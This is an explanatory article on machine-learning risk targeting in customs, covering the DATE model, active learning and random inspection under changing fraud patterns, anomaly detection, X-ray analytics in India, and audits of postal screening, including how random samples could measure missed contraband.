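The software first builds 100 decision trees from past declarations. Each tree sorts a declaration by up to four questions, and the answers form a rule, such as a weight over 100 kg with a quantity over five. A neural network then learns how much each rule matters for a given importer and type of goods. It predicts the probability of fraud and the extra tax that an inspection would bring in. Training minimises

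L = L_fraud + α · L_revenue + λ‖Θ‖²

The first two terms measure errors in the two predictions, and α sets how much revenue counts. The last term discourages large values of Θ, the network's adjustable numbers, so the network is less likely to memorise its examples. No term represents danger, so a false declaration that hides a weapon counts no more than one that hides unpaid tax.

The team tested the model on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. The last column of the table is calculated from the second.

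| Share of declarations opened | Fraudulent share of those opened | Share of all fraud found | Fraud rate among the declarations added at this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 92.7% | 41% | 92.7% |
| Top 2% | 80.8% | 72% | 69% |
| Top 5% | 38.8% | 86% | 11% |
| Top 10% | 20.2% | 90% | 1.7% |

This is far better than opening the 1% of shipments with the highest value, fewer than 3% of which were fraudulent. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 49.3% for the share of recoverable revenue in the top 1%, but that comes from ranking shipments by expected revenue, and only 82% of that ranking's top 1% were fraudulent. The top 1% in the table's ranking contained 45% of the recoverable revenue.

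A fault in the data may have made the task easier. For fraudulent declarations, the team received the values that officers had corrected after inspection, not the ones importers had declared. A model can't have those corrections when it scores a new shipment. Kim and colleagues multiplied the corrected values by about 0.6 and found similar results, especially for the top 1%. But multiplying the value and the tax by the same number doesn't change the ratio between them, which the model uses. An auditor should check that every field in the training data existed when the shipment would have been scored.

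DATE was also weaker on new goods. With officers opening the top 5% of each group, it found 73% of the fraud in tariff codes absent from its training data, compared with 79% to 95% in familiar ones.

### Parcels that nobody opened

Nigeria inspected nearly every import, so almost every declaration had an inspection result. Kim and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that customs offices in developed economies can inspect no more than 5% of imports. Nobody knows whether the declarations for the uninspected imports were true.

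This makes some of the model's mistakes much harder to correct than others. If it scores an honest importer too highly, officers open the shipments and find nothing, and the next version lowers the score. If it gives a new smuggling scheme a low score, nobody opens those shipments, so the next version has no examples of the scheme and the score stays low. The model can look accurate throughout, because most of the shipments officers open turn out to be fraudulent.

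Insurers have the same problem. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that insurers observe fraud only in the claims they investigate, so an investigation aimed at a familiar type of fraud can't reveal a new type.

Labelling unopened parcels as harmless would make the problem worse by teaching the model that undiscovered schemes are safe. Even when a parcel is opened, the result covers only what the officer checked. If the officer found that the value matched the invoice, the parcel may be recorded as "legitimate" whatever else was in the box.

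### High scores alone and mixed selection

A later paper from Kim's group, *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop* (2020), simulated this problem with records from three African countries that inspected nearly all imports. Each week, the model selected declarations for inspection, received results only for those, and was retrained. The inspection rate started at 100% and fell over several weeks to 10%. The team compared inspecting only the highest-scoring shipments with reserving a tenth of inspections for others, chosen either at random or because the model's predictions for them were uncertain.

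The last three columns show the revenue found as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

| Country | Years | Declarations | Fraud rate | High scores only | A tenth random | A tenth uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | 2013–2016 | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| N | 2013–2017 | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| T | 2015–2019 | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 57.6% |

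Reserving a tenth of inspections made little difference in M and N. In T, the model that used only high scores was hardly better than choosing every shipment at random, which found 11.1%. Trade in T had changed. For example, a different country became the main source of one group of goods in 2017.

Each approach selected 410,949 declarations in T for inspection. The high-score model's selections came from only 1,392 importers, and about 12% were fraudulent, compared with about 28% under mixed selection. The exploratory inspections were useful because the model learned from them, but they found fraud less than 6% of the time, below the national average, so a manager who judged them by their own results would probably have cancelled them.

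One importer in T made 59 shipments in just over two and a half years. Eight were fraudulent, and the simulated system opened none of them. An exploratory inspection then caught a fraud, and the retrained model found later ones. According to *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop*, 1,652 importers followed this pattern, and the high-score model selected only 74 of them for inspection.

To choose uncertain shipments, the software gives each one a weight based on its predicted probability of fraud, p:

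u = 1 − 1.8 × |p − 0.5|

The weight is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when the model is certain either way. The software multiplies the weight by the logarithm of the expected revenue, then picks shipments that differ from one another. Using this method for every inspection in T found 49.5% of the achievable revenue. But when the method chose only a tenth of the inspections, it was barely better than random picks. The team advises customs services to start with something simple.

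Random selection is also safer if the aim is to find dangerous goods. The model may give a new threat a low score with high certainty, and a cheap parcel is likely to bring in little revenue, so the uncertainty method would rarely choose a cheap parcel containing a new threat.

### When fraud patterns change

How many inspections to reserve for random selection is harder to settle. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, added a fourth African country, C, with 1.9 million declarations from 2016 to 2019. They simulated a 10% inspection rate, or 2% in M, where fraud was rarer and easier to detect. The best share of random inspections was 10% in T, 20% in C and zero in M and N. In C, inspecting only high-scoring declarations had worked best until 2018.

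The earlier paper used a different model and found the best share to be 30% in T and 1% in M. A customs service therefore can't simply copy another country's figure, or keep its own after changing the software.

Mai and colleagues built a system called ADAPT that adjusts the share automatically. It scores how much incoming declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, from 0 to 1. It then chooses a share within 0.25 of that score, favouring shares that have recently led to more fraud being found.

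| Country | Revenue found, high scores only | Revenue found, ADAPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | 14% | 44% |
| C | 26% | 28% |
| N | 74% | 71% |
| M | 62% | 56% |

The losses in M and N are like an insurance premium, small next to the gain in T. But even ADAPT found only 13.2% of the revenue available from new importers in T, compared with 1.1% for the high-score model. In Nigeria, inspecting the top 5% ranked by DATE, which was trained on complete results, had caught about 90% of new importers' frauds. The countries and models differ, so missing results may not fully explain the gap.

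ADAPT detects changes in the declarations, so a new threat with ordinary-looking paperwork would not prompt it to explore more.

### How many random inspections it takes

Suppose a new scheme accounts for one parcel in 1,000 and the model gives those parcels low scores. If officers open n parcels at random, the chance that they open at least one from the scheme is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 1,000 parcels this is about 63%. To reach 95%, officers need

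n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

which is about 3,000 parcels. If they recognise the scheme only half the time, they need about 6,000. Spread over a year, 3,000 inspections come to about 58 a week, so the first parcel from the scheme would turn up after about 17 weeks on average. A single find might be enough for an officer to write a rule, but a model usually needs more examples.

The loss depends on which inspections the service gives up. The next table uses DATE's results for 2017, when there were about 6,200 frauds, and assumes officers skip the 3,000 lowest-scoring shipments they would otherwise have opened.

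| Share of declarations opened | Number opened | Frauds missed by dropping 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27,644 | About 50 |
| 5% | 13,822 | About 320 |
| 2% | 5,529 | About 2,100 |

The random inspections would find some frauds too, but at most a few dozen. A service that opens many shipments therefore loses little by inspecting some at random, while one that opens few loses a great deal. A service that opens 2% might do better to reserve 300 random inspections a year and accept that finding such a scheme could take several years.

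### What applies to dangerous goods

Any model that learns from its own selections lacks results for the items it did not select, whether the aim is to recover tax or to find explosives. Random inspection can also help with contraband that arrives regularly, such as drugs or gun parts.

Random inspection can't do much about a rare attack. If one parcel in a million is dangerous, officers would have to open about three million at random for a 95% chance of finding one. Missing a tax fraud also matters less, because fraudsters repeat themselves. The importer in T was still worth catching after eight missed frauds, but one missed incendiary can destroy an aircraft. Customs can also collect tax after the goods arrive, whereas a bomb has to be found before loading, which is why governments introduced advance cargo data after the 2010 parcel plot.

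A security agency would also have to change the model's objective. In its notice offering DATE to members, the WCO describes the output as the risk of undervaluation and an estimate of additional revenue. The agency could replace revenue with expected harm, but it would have very few confirmed attacks to train on. The man who posted the 2024 incendiary parcels allegedly used false identity details, so a model would probably have had no history for him.

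Sharing data could help when one country has already discovered a scheme that is new to another. *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection* (Park, Kim and Cha) proposes a platform through which customs services could share what their models have learned. The platform would not help with a scheme that no member had found.

### Newer models that need no inspection results

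Some recent work avoids the problem of missing inspection results by looking for unusual trade. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) applied anomaly detection to 100,000 trade records, added flags for vague descriptions, and marked 1,288 shipments as high priority. This work is closer to security screening than DATE is, because the goods themselves are harmful.

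The study's main check was that the software detected a surge of very large shipments in early 2021, which Bin Ramli linked to the AIM Act, a US law that phases down hydrofluorocarbons. These chemicals replaced ozone-depleting substances and do not deplete ozone themselves. Detecting the surge shows that the software can pick up a change in the market, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,288 shipments were illegal. Kim and colleagues had tested one of the same techniques, an isolation forest, on the Nigerian data. Of the 1% of declarations that it ranked as most unusual, 5.6% were fraudulent, which is two and a half times the average rate but far below DATE's 92.7%.

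Bin Ramli's *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) looks for categories of goods whose reported volumes rise as prices fall, a possible sign of mislabelled waste. It reports 93.75% accuracy in flagging high-risk segments of trade, but an officer would still have to decide which shipments within a segment to open.

### Comparing X-ray images with declarations in India

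India's customs service combines records and images. *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026), an article in the WCO's magazine, describes a system that the service began developing in 2022. The system scans containers and other cargo. The article does not mention parcels.

One model suggests the type of goods in the image, and another locates particular objects. A third checks whether the contents look as uniform as the declared goods should. The fourth predicts the container's weight from the density of the declared goods and flags possible differences. Officers read the image themselves, alongside the models' results, and decide whether it is suspicious.

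At Indian seaports, officers have found cigarettes in cargo declared as air fresheners and firecrackers in a consignment declared as "miscellaneous items". Such a vague description would have been little help in finding the firecrackers, so the object detector or an officer may have detected them.

Utpat and colleagues report a higher hit rate (the share of the models' predictions that led officers to an irregularity) but give no figures. A hit rate also doesn't measure how many irregularities the system missed, so software that flagged only the ten most obvious containers a year could have a hit rate of 100%.

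The scanners examine only cargo that a separate risk system has selected. If that system gives a scheme's cargo a low score, nobody scans it, and the image models get no examples of the scheme. Scanning some containers at random would help both systems and cost less than opening them. The article also suggests that models could adapt continuously to officers' feedback. Airport software makers told CASRA they would avoid continuous adaptation, and in customs it would make the models depend even more on what the risk system selects.

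### Audits of automated targeting

Government auditors have examined the management of postal targeting more closely than its accuracy. The US DHS Inspector General found that CBP did not consistently target suspicious mail for inspection at its eight international mail facilities, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a campaign group. HSToday reported that CBP had not evaluated whether its screening was effective.

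Canada's border agency, the CBSA, published *Audit of postal operations*, an internal audit of its three international mail centres. Auditors visited all three, consulted more than 55 people and reviewed over 100 documents. They tested whether controls were well designed, but excluded the controls and system improvements in a modernisation programme, which had introduced the software that assesses mail before it arrives. Staff maintain the software's targets, and the audit does not mention machine learning.

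The auditors found no formal process for identifying new postal risks and too little monitoring of whether the operation worked. They also found that the agency had not updated its manual or its agreement with Canada Post to reflect a 2017 change that lets officers open letters of 30 grams or less when they have reasonable grounds. Officers might therefore never receive such letters to examine, a possible gap that no scoring model could close. Management agreed to track risks and monitor effectiveness.

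Poor records can undermine a risk score too. Another Canadian review found that officers had relied on outdated and inaccurate data to decide which ships to search, according to CSCB's *Border officers relied on outdated intel*.

GAO analysed a random sample of air cargo shipment data from 2019, but records alone can't show how many dangerous shipments a targeting system fails to flag.

As with random images at checkpoints, opening a random sample of the unselected parcels would provide that figure. Suppose a service handles a million parcels, opens the 30,000 with the highest scores and finds contraband in 1,500. Officers then open 5,000 of the remaining 970,000 at random and find contraband in five. At that rate, the system missed about 970 parcels with contraband and caught about 61% of the total. With only five finds, the true share could be from about 40% to 83%. A sample of 20,000 with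 20 finds would narrow the range to between 50% and 72%.

Auditors can test how the system scores threats too rare to appear in such a sample without posting any parcels. They could enter records modelled on the 2024 incendiary parcels, with new senders and ordinary descriptions, and see which ones the system selects. They could then change one field at a time to find out whether selection depends on the route and the sender or only on details an attacker can easily change.
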